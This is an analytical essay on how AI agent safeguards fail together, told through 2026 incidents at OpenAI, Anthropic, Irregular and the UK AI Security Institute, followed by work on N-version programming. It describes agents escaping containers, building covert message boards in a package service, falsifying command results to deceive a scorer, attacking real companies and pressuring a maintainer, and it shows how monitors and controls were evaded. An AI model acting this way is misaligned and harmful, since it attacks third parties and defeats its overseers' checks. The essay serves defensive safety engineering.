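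Google promised to redesign Service Control to "fail open", so that it still serves requests if one of its checks breaks. This makes sense for quotas, since exceeding a usage limit for an hour does little harm, but it would be dangerous for permissions, because unauthorized requests would be allowed. Google's report does not specify which checks will fail open.

A later outage is another reason for caution about relying on separate regions and sites. On 20 October 2026, a power failure disabled one of three zones in a UK region of Google's cloud. Services in the other zones were also affected, which Google Cloud (2026) attributes partly to a surge in demand and partly to control-plane dependencies between zones. If a customer had put an agent in one zone and its monitor in another, the two would have been less separate than their locations suggested.

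### When an AI safeguard stops working

The same choice between failing open and failing closed applies to AI filters. On 27 February 2026, a faulty configuration change disrupted a safety-filtering service that supports all of Google's Gemini models. According to Google Cloud, business customers then received errors for almost two hours. This is consistent with a filter that fails closed, but Google did not say in its report whether the replies that did get through had been filtered.

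Whether a safeguard fails open or closed often depends on its position. If the agent's traffic has to pass through a barrier, the traffic stops when the barrier breaks down. A monitor observes from outside that path, so the agent can keep running when the monitor fails. The table applies this to the example deployment.

| Safeguard | What happens if it stops working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Launch check | New runs can't start, but current ones continue | Closed for new runs only |
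| Container boundary and system-call filter | If the kernel crashes, the agent's code stops too | Closed |
| Outbound proxy | The agent loses its connection, unless it can bypass the proxy | Closed if a firewall blocks other routes |
| Output classifier | The harness either holds replies or delivers them unchecked | Depends on the harness |
| Host sensor | The agent continues unobserved | Open |
| Log collector | The agent continues, and some records may be lost | Open |

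The company can make the monitors fail closed by stopping the agent's tools whenever a monitor stops reporting. Every monitor crash then interrupts the agent's work, and after enough interruptions engineers will want to remove the rule. Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer keys after an outage, which left a key from 2016 valid in 2023. Google decided to make some checks fail open after a different outage.

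Interruptions are easier to tolerate if they disrupt less work. The harness could pause the agent and save its progress instead of ending the run. It could also pause only risky actions, so that without a monitor the bug-fixing agent could still read project files and run tests but not use the network or any passwords. Pausing only risky actions works only if the sandbox can enforce the restriction without relying on the monitor.

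The case for failing closed is stronger against an attacker. If a filter fails open, an attacker can use even a minor bug to crash it and get past it, whereas if it fails closed, the same bug only lets them interrupt the service. The exception is any command that ends a run, which should work even when the systems that normally approve commands are down.

Neither setting helps when an attacker takes over a shared component and keeps it running. Microsoft's mail service accepted Storm-0558's forged tokens and delivered the mail as normal, so a rule that halts activity when a safeguard breaks down would not have been triggered.

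## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the shared component, an internal package service, also kept running for most of the attack. Models taking a test of hacking ability used it to exchange messages and reach the internet while it continued to supply software packages. Some of the models then broke into Hugging Face.

The two fullest accounts, OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August. For the second, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied records of what the agents did and wrote. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

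### The intended containment

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must turn a particular flaw in a program into a working attack. It proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data the program should have protected. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on this test in July. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be highly persistent and never meant to release it.

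Each run had its own container inside a virtual machine, with separate network controls. The rules varied because some research tasks needed a browser and others needed no network. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first public account on 21 July that it allowed network access in these tests only for installing software packages.

The packages came from Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines. It was a package mirror like the one in the example deployment, which is a sensible design. But OpenAI wanted to keep the agents off the internet and their runs separate, and Artifactory could reach the internet and accepted requests from many runs. Many of those runs logged in with the same credential.

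Anderson warned in 1972 that any program exempt from a security check becomes part of the security mechanism, and must be tamper-proof and simple enough to verify. The package service was exempt from the rule against internet access and, in effect, from the rule against contact between agents. It was a large commercial product designed to distribute software, not to enforce either rule.

### The sequence of events

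| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service, and an internal team notices at around this time |
| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator rights over the service |
| 27 June | First alert: staff investigate and let the test continue |
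| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks the service offline; after a second alert, staff discover the takeover |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt service online and resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 9 July | Many agents break out of their containers into the surrounding virtual machines |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet |
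| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | Third alert: agents gain administrator control of an OpenAI cluster, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production machines, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one container to having administrator-level access on several clusters. Hugging Face did not know at first which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

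The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and some of these may be impossible. Within hours of starting the July message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Many joined the attack on Hugging Face to learn about this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

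### Supply route, message board and exit

Agents created the first message board without exploiting a security flaw. The shared credential let them store files in the package service, where other agents could read them. After OpenAI removed the credential from new runs and rebuilt the service, agents found another place in it to leave messages. Wijk and colleagues note that the product was not designed to prevent its users from communicating. They counted about 1,200 agents on the main July board, which carried more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

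The board defeated the separation between attempts, a safeguard that is easy to leave off a diagram. Attackers working alone each have to find their own way out, but the board let every agent use what one had discovered. After an agent posted a working method of reading files from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined in.

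Sharing also reduced how much the agents lost as a group when one crashed. Agents near the end of their runs volunteered for risky experiments, and the others learned from the results. One agent warned the rest to stop a certain experiment after several volunteers fell silent. Wijk and colleagues found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before that warning, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours, but did not confirm that the experiment was the cause. OpenAI's timeline lists no security alert that day.

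The most damaging of the three uses was as an exit to the internet. The service had internet access to fetch packages, and agents exploited flaws in it to make it fetch other things. On OpenAI's network, this traffic came from a machine that was allowed to connect.

OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July show how hard it was to stop agents from reaching outside sites while the service stayed in place. Staff restricted the requests agents could make and blocked the parts of the service that had given them administrator rights. The rebuild also happened to erase the old message board. Three early attempts to reach outside sites failed, but less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, an agent reached a public website through it.

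In the NRC's terms, OpenAI had corrected a proximate cause. The deeper problem was that every agent could still send requests to a complicated program with its own internet connection. OpenAI blocked the research environment's access to the service after the third alert, and later removed the service from that environment.

Agents also targeted the supply route. Starting on 9 July, they replaced a trusted container image in the service's store with one of their own. If OpenAI's test system had started a new container from the replacement, it would have run the agents' code automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

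On 13 July agents also stole the key that the service used to sign its login tokens, which let them make administrator tokens. This resembles Storm-0558's theft from Microsoft, though this key covered only one service. Six days later, in a separate test, agents running on a different model found that a publicly readable part of the service's storage contained a copy of the key and the means to use it. They regained administrator access without repeating the original break-in.

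### The container and the network control

On 9 July many agents broke out of their containers into the surrounding virtual machines and shared code for doing so on the message board. By the end of the day at least 30 had falsified the results of their own commands. Wijk and colleagues explain that agents had to break out before they could do this. OpenAI's report describes two agents that gained full control of their virtual machines that day. The second then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network control blocked the connection.

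The network control blocked the agent even though the agent controlled the machine it was running on, including the kernel. This is the best evidence in the incident that separating safeguards works. The firewall outside the worker in the example deployment would serve the same purpose. After being blocked, the agent reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the package service, which the network rules allowed it to contact.

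The order of events suggests that the agents did not need to take over a virtual machine to reach the internet. Other agents had done so through the rebuilt service on 8 July, a day before the first takeover in OpenAI's account. An exploitable flaw in the package service was therefore a minimal cut set with a single element for the outcome "an agent reaches the internet". Neither a perfect container boundary nor a network control that blocked every direct connection would have prevented this.

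Some barriers held. OpenAI reports that agents took over virtual machines, but not the physical computers beneath them. On 9 July agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its platform and isolation were intact, so the damage there was limited to one customer's container. At Hugging Face, one agent obtained a machine's temporary credentials and tried to use them to read the cluster's stored secrets, but was denied access.

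On 19 July, agents already running code inside the package service took over the kernel of the machine it ran on, through a publicly known flaw, and gained administrator control of the cluster. That afternoon they had also read 956 entries in OpenAI's store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. The systems and the software that monitored them shared this store. OpenAI does not report that the agents used the sensor credentials, but an attacker more interested in hiding might have tried them first.

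| Safeguard | What happened to it | Part played by the package service |
|---|---|---|
| Separation between agents | Lost in May, and again on 8 July | Carried the messages |
| Container boundary | Lost to at least 30 agents by the end of 9 July | Carried code for breaking out from one agent to another |
| Outbound network control | Refused a direct connection, but agents went around it | Provided the way around |
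| Security monitoring | Raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | Activity in the service helped to trigger it |
| Reasoning monitors | Not running on these tests | None |
| Power to stop the tests | Worked once staff used it | None |

### Three alerts

Monitoring detected the problem a full two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the response failed. On 27 June, a security tool correctly flagged an agent scanning the research network, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. They also found that agents were using the package service to leave each other messages and to reach other systems. The staff on call still advised that there was no need to stop the test.

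On 5 July, responders found stronger evidence when they discovered an unauthorised user account and signs that agents had administrator control. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, which briefly halted the activity, but they treated the problem mainly as a flaw in the service. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although the June responders had seen it and another internal team had noticed one in May. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signs should have led to an earlier response.

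The third alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when the security tool flagged unusual use of accounts connected with the package service. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, the agents read the 956 secrets, took over the kernel and created a new administrator account. OpenAI had fully blocked new runs by 20 July.

OpenAI's timeline lists no OpenAI alert between the restart on 7 July and 19 July, a period that covers the entire attack on Hugging Face. The attack had already lost most of its force by the time Hugging Face shut the agents out. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended these runs but do not know which. If the agents had not happened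 to stop, Hugging Face might have suffered more damage before its defenders acted.

### Safeguards that were not running

OpenAI turned off several of its usual protections for the test, including the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. The agents also lacked the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its products and the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions before they run. In later experiments, ChatGPT's instructions and harness made models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions when OpenAI ran it over records of the incident.

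These results are encouraging but preliminary, and OpenAI produced them itself. A developer also cannot simply leave the safeguards on when testing a model's maximum hacking ability, because the test has to let the model try to hack.

The absence of monitors that read models' reasoning is harder to justify. OpenAI already used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. A monitor that only alerts staff would not have lowered the models' scores. The agents' reasoning was also easy to read. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task before continuing with it.

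OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible given how openly the agents wrote, but OpenAI made the estimate after the incident and used what it had learned to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. The agents had also reached the internet about three days before the breach, so a warning "more than a day" ahead could still have come after they had internet access.

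Staff also have to act on alerts. In June, the on-call staff received a correct alert but let the test continue. OpenAI now requires responders to the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had applied to the June alert, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened.

### Falsified transcripts

A monitor can only assess what is in its records. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they evaluated, about 7%, were falsified in places. Agents that had broken out of their containers could interfere with the software that ran their commands and returned the results, so a transcript might show one command when the machine had run another. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

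Every case of falsification the investigators found was a small and obvious trial, and the agents wrote that they aimed to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. The investigators could not rule out subtler falsification, which would be harder to find, but they would have expected to see some intermediate cases if it had been happening.

OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. The two statements seem to conflict because the investigators' transcripts came from OpenAI and contained false results.

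The two accounts may describe different things. Agents could edit some log files inside their own containers, but both accounts indicate that this did not change the official record. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent rewrote an earlier part of its real transcript. An intact log can still be misleading if it stores a false result that the agent's machine sent. Alternatively, OpenAI's graders and monitors may use records other than the transcripts it gave the investigators, although Wijk and colleagues guess that a model checking for cheating would have used transcripts like theirs. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing what its graders and monitors received for the commands in the 96 transcripts.

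The falsified transcripts show that a monitor that reads the results of an agent's commands depends on the machine where those commands run. An agent that takes over that machine can get past the container boundary and also feed the monitor false results, so both safeguards depend on the same machine. The agent's reasoning is harder to falsify this way, and the investigators found no sign that agents tried to disguise their reasoning to fool the scorer. The steps an agent took to set up the deception were also visible in its transcript, so a monitor checking for those steps could have flagged everything that followed as unreliable.

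### Limits of the outside inquiry

The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues is valuable because few outsiders have ever had such access to a developer's records after an incident, but its scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's handling of the incident. The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the first message boards in May and the takeover of OpenAI's cluster on 19 July. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They could ask for data but could not collect it from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out.

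OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about the text, though they stand by their findings.

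The amount of material was also a problem, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They noticed no lying by these agents, but the agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. An early search for deception missed the falsified commands, which were found only on the third visit, after OpenAI had supplied a much larger set of transcripts. The 7% figure is therefore more likely too low than too high.

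### Testing the argument for total failure

The first premise, that every safeguard depends on S, was false for the package service, the obvious candidate for the component whose loss would defeat everything. The container boundary and the security monitoring did not need the service to work, and neither did the outbound control when it refused the direct connection on 9 July. The separation between agents did depend on the service, and so did the ban on internet access, because the service was exempt from that ban.

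The second premise was also mostly false. Administrator rights over the service let agents change its contents and user accounts, but OpenAI does not report that these rights gave them control over the network rules. The agents bypassed those rules instead. The premise came closer to being true on 19 July, when agents controlled a whole cluster and had read credentials for the monitoring sensors, but the monitoring tool had raised its alert by then.

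The third premise, that nothing outside S stops or reveals the attack in time, held for the harm to Hugging Face. People had detected the early stages of the attack, and accurate warnings reached staff on 27 June and 5 July, but no lasting action followed until after the break-in. Hugging Face's defenders limited the damage but did not prevent it.

The incident was therefore a chain of exploits through a heavily shared component, and no single exploit defeated every safeguard. The agents used separate flaws to break out of containers, misuse the package service, enter Hugging Face and take over a kernel. OpenAI tried to break the chain in early July by fixing a flaw in the package service, but the agents found another in it within two days. Because so many agents were searching for flaws and sharing what they found, removing the service was a more reliable way to break the chain than repairing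 it.

OpenAI concludes that prevention, detection and mitigation each need several independent controls, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once. It also advises developers to assume that models will attack the controls themselves, and to keep retesting, because several harmless-looking changes can together create a gap.

The incident supports this advice, but it also shows that separate controls can share an exception. OpenAI's container boundary and network control were separate, and on 9 July one still worked after the other had failed. Both let agents contact the package service, because agents needed packages. OpenAI has since added a second layer of network isolation for high-risk work, but a second layer would have achieved little in July if it had allowed the same exception.

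## One wrong setting or one supplier behind several safeguards

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations from test machines with a live internet connection. Neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests had known about the connection. The models needed no exploit to get online, whereas OpenAI's agents had to exploit flaws in a package service.

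### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Staff began the review and stopped all hacking tests on 23 July, and identified the three incidents the next day. All three happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that assesses hacking ability for several AI developers. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional organisation's network and retrieve a flag.

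In the first incident, Irregular had given the fictional target a name that matched a real website's domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target in four runs, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

In the second, Claude Mythos 5 found the simulated company's setup instructions for a Python package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.

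In the third case, an internal research model that could not reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that it was attacking a real target. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic later re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

The attacks used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, but the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed them.

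In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. In one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems, which brought the number of incidents to four. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

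The second search was larger and used a better method. The first covered runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have got online. But the incidents had happened because people were wrong about which machines were online, and an audit that starts from such beliefs can easily repeat the mistake. The second search did not depend on them because it looked for traces that a connection leaves.

### One false belief behind several safeguards

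The belief that the machines were offline affected at least four decisions, most obviously one about the environment itself. Anthropic accepts that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped expose the problem sooner.

Anthropic's second decision was to tell Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, without limiting where it could look for the flag. An instruction to stay off the internet would have applied whether or not the connection was open. The false statement gave the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the machines' clocks showed 2026.

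A better prompt would probably have prevented some of the attacks but not all. Anthropic at first attributed Claude's behaviour largely to the false statement, then revised this view after further experiments. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was easier to deter, and clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed.

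The third decision was to run the tests without the usual classifiers. Anthropic considers this safe only if the test is properly contained, so the decision depended on the same belief that the tests were contained. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a public model, would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic has studied in depth.

The fourth was how closely to watch the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic does not directly blame the false belief for this, but it concedes that a test range containing only fictional systems "may appear to be low-risk".

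Sampling is a poor way to find something so rare. The first search found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. If reviewers had read a random tenth of the transcripts, they would have had about a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of seeing at least one of the six. They would also have had to recognise the attack as real, and they could only have done so after it was over.

A model can pass the false belief on to its monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results.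 A simple rule that flags any connection to an outside address would not have the monitors' weakness, because it ignores the model's reasoning.

Anthropic acknowledged on 31 August that its protection had rested mostly on one safeguard, the way the test environment was set up. This is a more serious criticism than saying that several layers failed together. Some other layers were absent or switched off, so the network setting was a single point of failure for prevention. "Common-cause failure" is a better description once detection is included, because Anthropic and Irregular both had records they could have examined more thoroughly, and both thought the machines were offline.

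### Four developers at one testing company

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reported that a model had attacked a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Meta disclosed an incident on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that Meta blamed an error by its testing partner. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model had changed the victim's internal systems.

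Google was the fourth. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that Google's Gemini models got into three companies' systems in May during a test at Irregular. Willison (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that Google knew about the intrusions in July but did not think public disclosure was warranted. Google's reasons were that the models had done no harm and had stopped each intrusion when they discovered that the company was real.

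| Developer | Real targets | Public disclosure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations, then a fourth incident | 30 July and September |
| OpenAI | One website | 4 August |
| Meta | One company | 5 August |
| Google | Three companies | 18 September |

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the problem to "a single evaluation scenario" and describes the later disclosures as the same underlying issue. Anthropic, however, counts a different scenario for each of its first three incidents, possibly because Irregular's account is mainly about the scenario with the clashing name, which affected several customers. Irregular normally checks that its fictional names are unused, but it missed this little-known domain. The clash explains why models chose that website, but not the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets, both of which needed only an open connection.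 The open connection is therefore the better candidate for the common cause.

Why the connection was open is less clear. Anthropic cites both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between the two companies, and Irregular has promised to document each test's setup more clearly with its customers. Someone may have made a technical mistake, or the companies may have disagreed about the intended setup without realizing it. Testing the connection before the run would have revealed that it was open in either case.

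All four developers had sent models to the same supplier, whose tests had the same fault, though an outsider would have seen four separate safety programmes with different models, staff and security teams. Anthropic's internal security played no part in its incidents, because the tests ran in Irregular's environment. The NRC has a similar concern about reactors that share a site. Here the coupling factor was a supplier, which is easy to miss in a diagram of any one company's safeguards.

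The earliest known incident was in January, so the problem went unreported for about six months. Irregular says it was hard to see because models strayed in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks that the model is supposed to make. Ordinary security tools flag most of those attacks too. This explains why monitoring was difficult, but not why nobody tested the connection. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models offline during tests was a matter of "basic control measures". Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely.

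Using an outside tester does not relieve a developer of responsibility for oversight. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) made this point in a letter to Meta that questioned the company's own containment, real-time detection and process for approving tests with reduced safeguards.

An advantage of a shared supplier is that a single discovery can protect all the developers who use it. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. With four separate suppliers, the same mistake would probably not have affected all four developers, but each developer might have had to find mistakes on its own.

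### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In the same week, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident involving agents it had deliberately connected to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' classifiers. It ran 122 attempts at hacking challenges, using seven models. In 10 of the attempts, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

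In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that real-world harm resulted.

AISI's own security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, when it detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. The response was much better than at Irregular, where months passed before anyone noticed. AISI's monitoring did not depend on a belief that the machines were offline, and staff who knew about the connection could quickly understand the alert.

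But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, up to three days before the alert. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the tests as they ran, and the agent attracted attention only because it used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the project. An agent using an ordinary connection might have escaped notice for longer. AISI found the other cases by reviewing the transcripts afterwards.

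AISI had made a different assumption, that models with safety training would not use their internet access against real people. This one assumption led AISI to leave the connection open, without a dedicated monitor or explicit instructions about using the internet. AISI admits that it judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models became more capable. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution, but agents misbehaved in other runs without this mistake.

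No agent tried to break out of the sandbox that separated the tests from AISI's other systems, so the sandbox went untested. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests, which allowed it to resume most of its work.

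### Is a wrong setting a bigger danger than a shared kernel?

These incidents support the objection that engineers focus on kernels and hypervisors when wrong settings are the more common danger. Models from four developers reached real targets from Irregular's tests without a sandbox exploit. After July, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal tests. Where it had used its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Neither a stronger kernel nor a microVM would have blocked Irregular's open connection.

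The objection is probably right about how often each problem has occurred so far, but it is weaker as a forecast. A model with an open connection has no need to attack the kernel, so we can't infer much from the incidents at Irregular about whether it could have done so. OpenAI's agents did exploit flaws when the direct route was closed, and took over a kernel. Irregular thinks that better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents like its own, but warns that this may not be true of stronger models.

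A wrong setting and a shared kernel can both help explain the same failure. The wrong setting is usually the cause, and the shared kernel is a reason that one cause affects several safeguards. Azurescape involved both an old container flaw and a credential that Microsoft had no need to send.

One wrong setting can also defeat safeguards that run on separate machines. Suppose the company with the bug-fixing agent generates the proxy's list of approved destinations and the outside firewall's rules from one file. An engineer who adds a wrong destination to that file opens both safeguards to it, even though the worker's kernel cannot control the firewall. Comparing the two sets of rules would not reveal the error, because they would agree. The company could check for it by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside the agent's container, and refuse to start the agent if the attempt succeeds.

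The two dangers do compete for engineers' time. It makes sense to check the connection first, because doing so takes little work and an open connection makes every other barrier to the internet irrelevant. Once the connection is closed, the main remaining ways out are flaws in the kernel and in any permitted service.

### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it also follows internally:

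- **Isolation:** Tests run by default in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's own interface, with the access keys kept outside. Someone verifies this before every evaluation.
- **A trial escape:** The model first looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration, then tries to get out under close human supervision, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
- **A solvable task:** The tester confirms that the challenge has a solution.
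- **Explicit scope:** The prompt lists permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, worded as instructions and not as claims about the environment.
- **Live monitoring:** A monitor that knows the permitted scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

Tests that need internet access are an exception, which Anthropic and the tester consider together.

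Verification is the most valuable of these because it checks the belief that the others depended on in July. The rule about solvable tasks is less obvious but addresses a common trigger. In two of Anthropic's first three incidents, the model looked elsewhere after it had trouble reaching its intended target. An instruction to stay in scope is still useful if the network turns out to be open, though the experiments on Mythos 5 suggest that a persistent model may find reasons to ignore it. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

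Anthropic's rules do not specify who should verify the isolation. If the tester checks its own work and the developer accepts the result, both may again share the same mistaken belief, so the developer should run its own connection test. The model's interface is also an exception to the ban on outside connections, as the package service was at OpenAI. An interface that only accepts and returns text should be easier to secure, but a tester still needs to confirm that an agent cannot use it to reach anything else.

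## Whether different designs fail independently

Engineers use the term diversity for building safeguards differently to guard against a shared flaw, for example by having two companies' models check the same output. Diverse safeguards do not necessarily fail independently, because two very different filters can still miss the same attack. Diversity alone therefore does not justify multiplying their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

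Since the late 1970s, when researchers proposed N-version programming, software engineers have argued about whether different designs fail independently. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, the versions all run on the same input, and a voter selects the majority answer. With three versions, one team's mistake does no harm as long as the other two avoid it. The method was rare outside safety-critical work because N versions cost about N times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions again.

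### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of the idea is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other.

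Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. The tests differed for each version, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the versions on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

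Separate failure rates can be misleading about how often two programs fail together. A program from Virginia failed on 323 tests and one from Irvine failed on 936, in each case less than one test in a thousand. The Irvine program failed on all 323 tests that the Virginia program failed, so it would have been useless as a backup for it. By the product rule, which assumes independent failures, the two should almost never have failed together.

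About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, even though the programmers had not copied from each other. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can give wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero.

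Diversity still helped a great deal. An average version failed on about 700 of the million tests, while an average group of three, taking a majority vote, failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed on about 1, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of almost 40. These figures are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in their review, *Modelling software design diversity*, that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

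### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students criticized the experiment. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual process, a small problem and too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment with six programs in six languages, in which the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted included only one identical pair.

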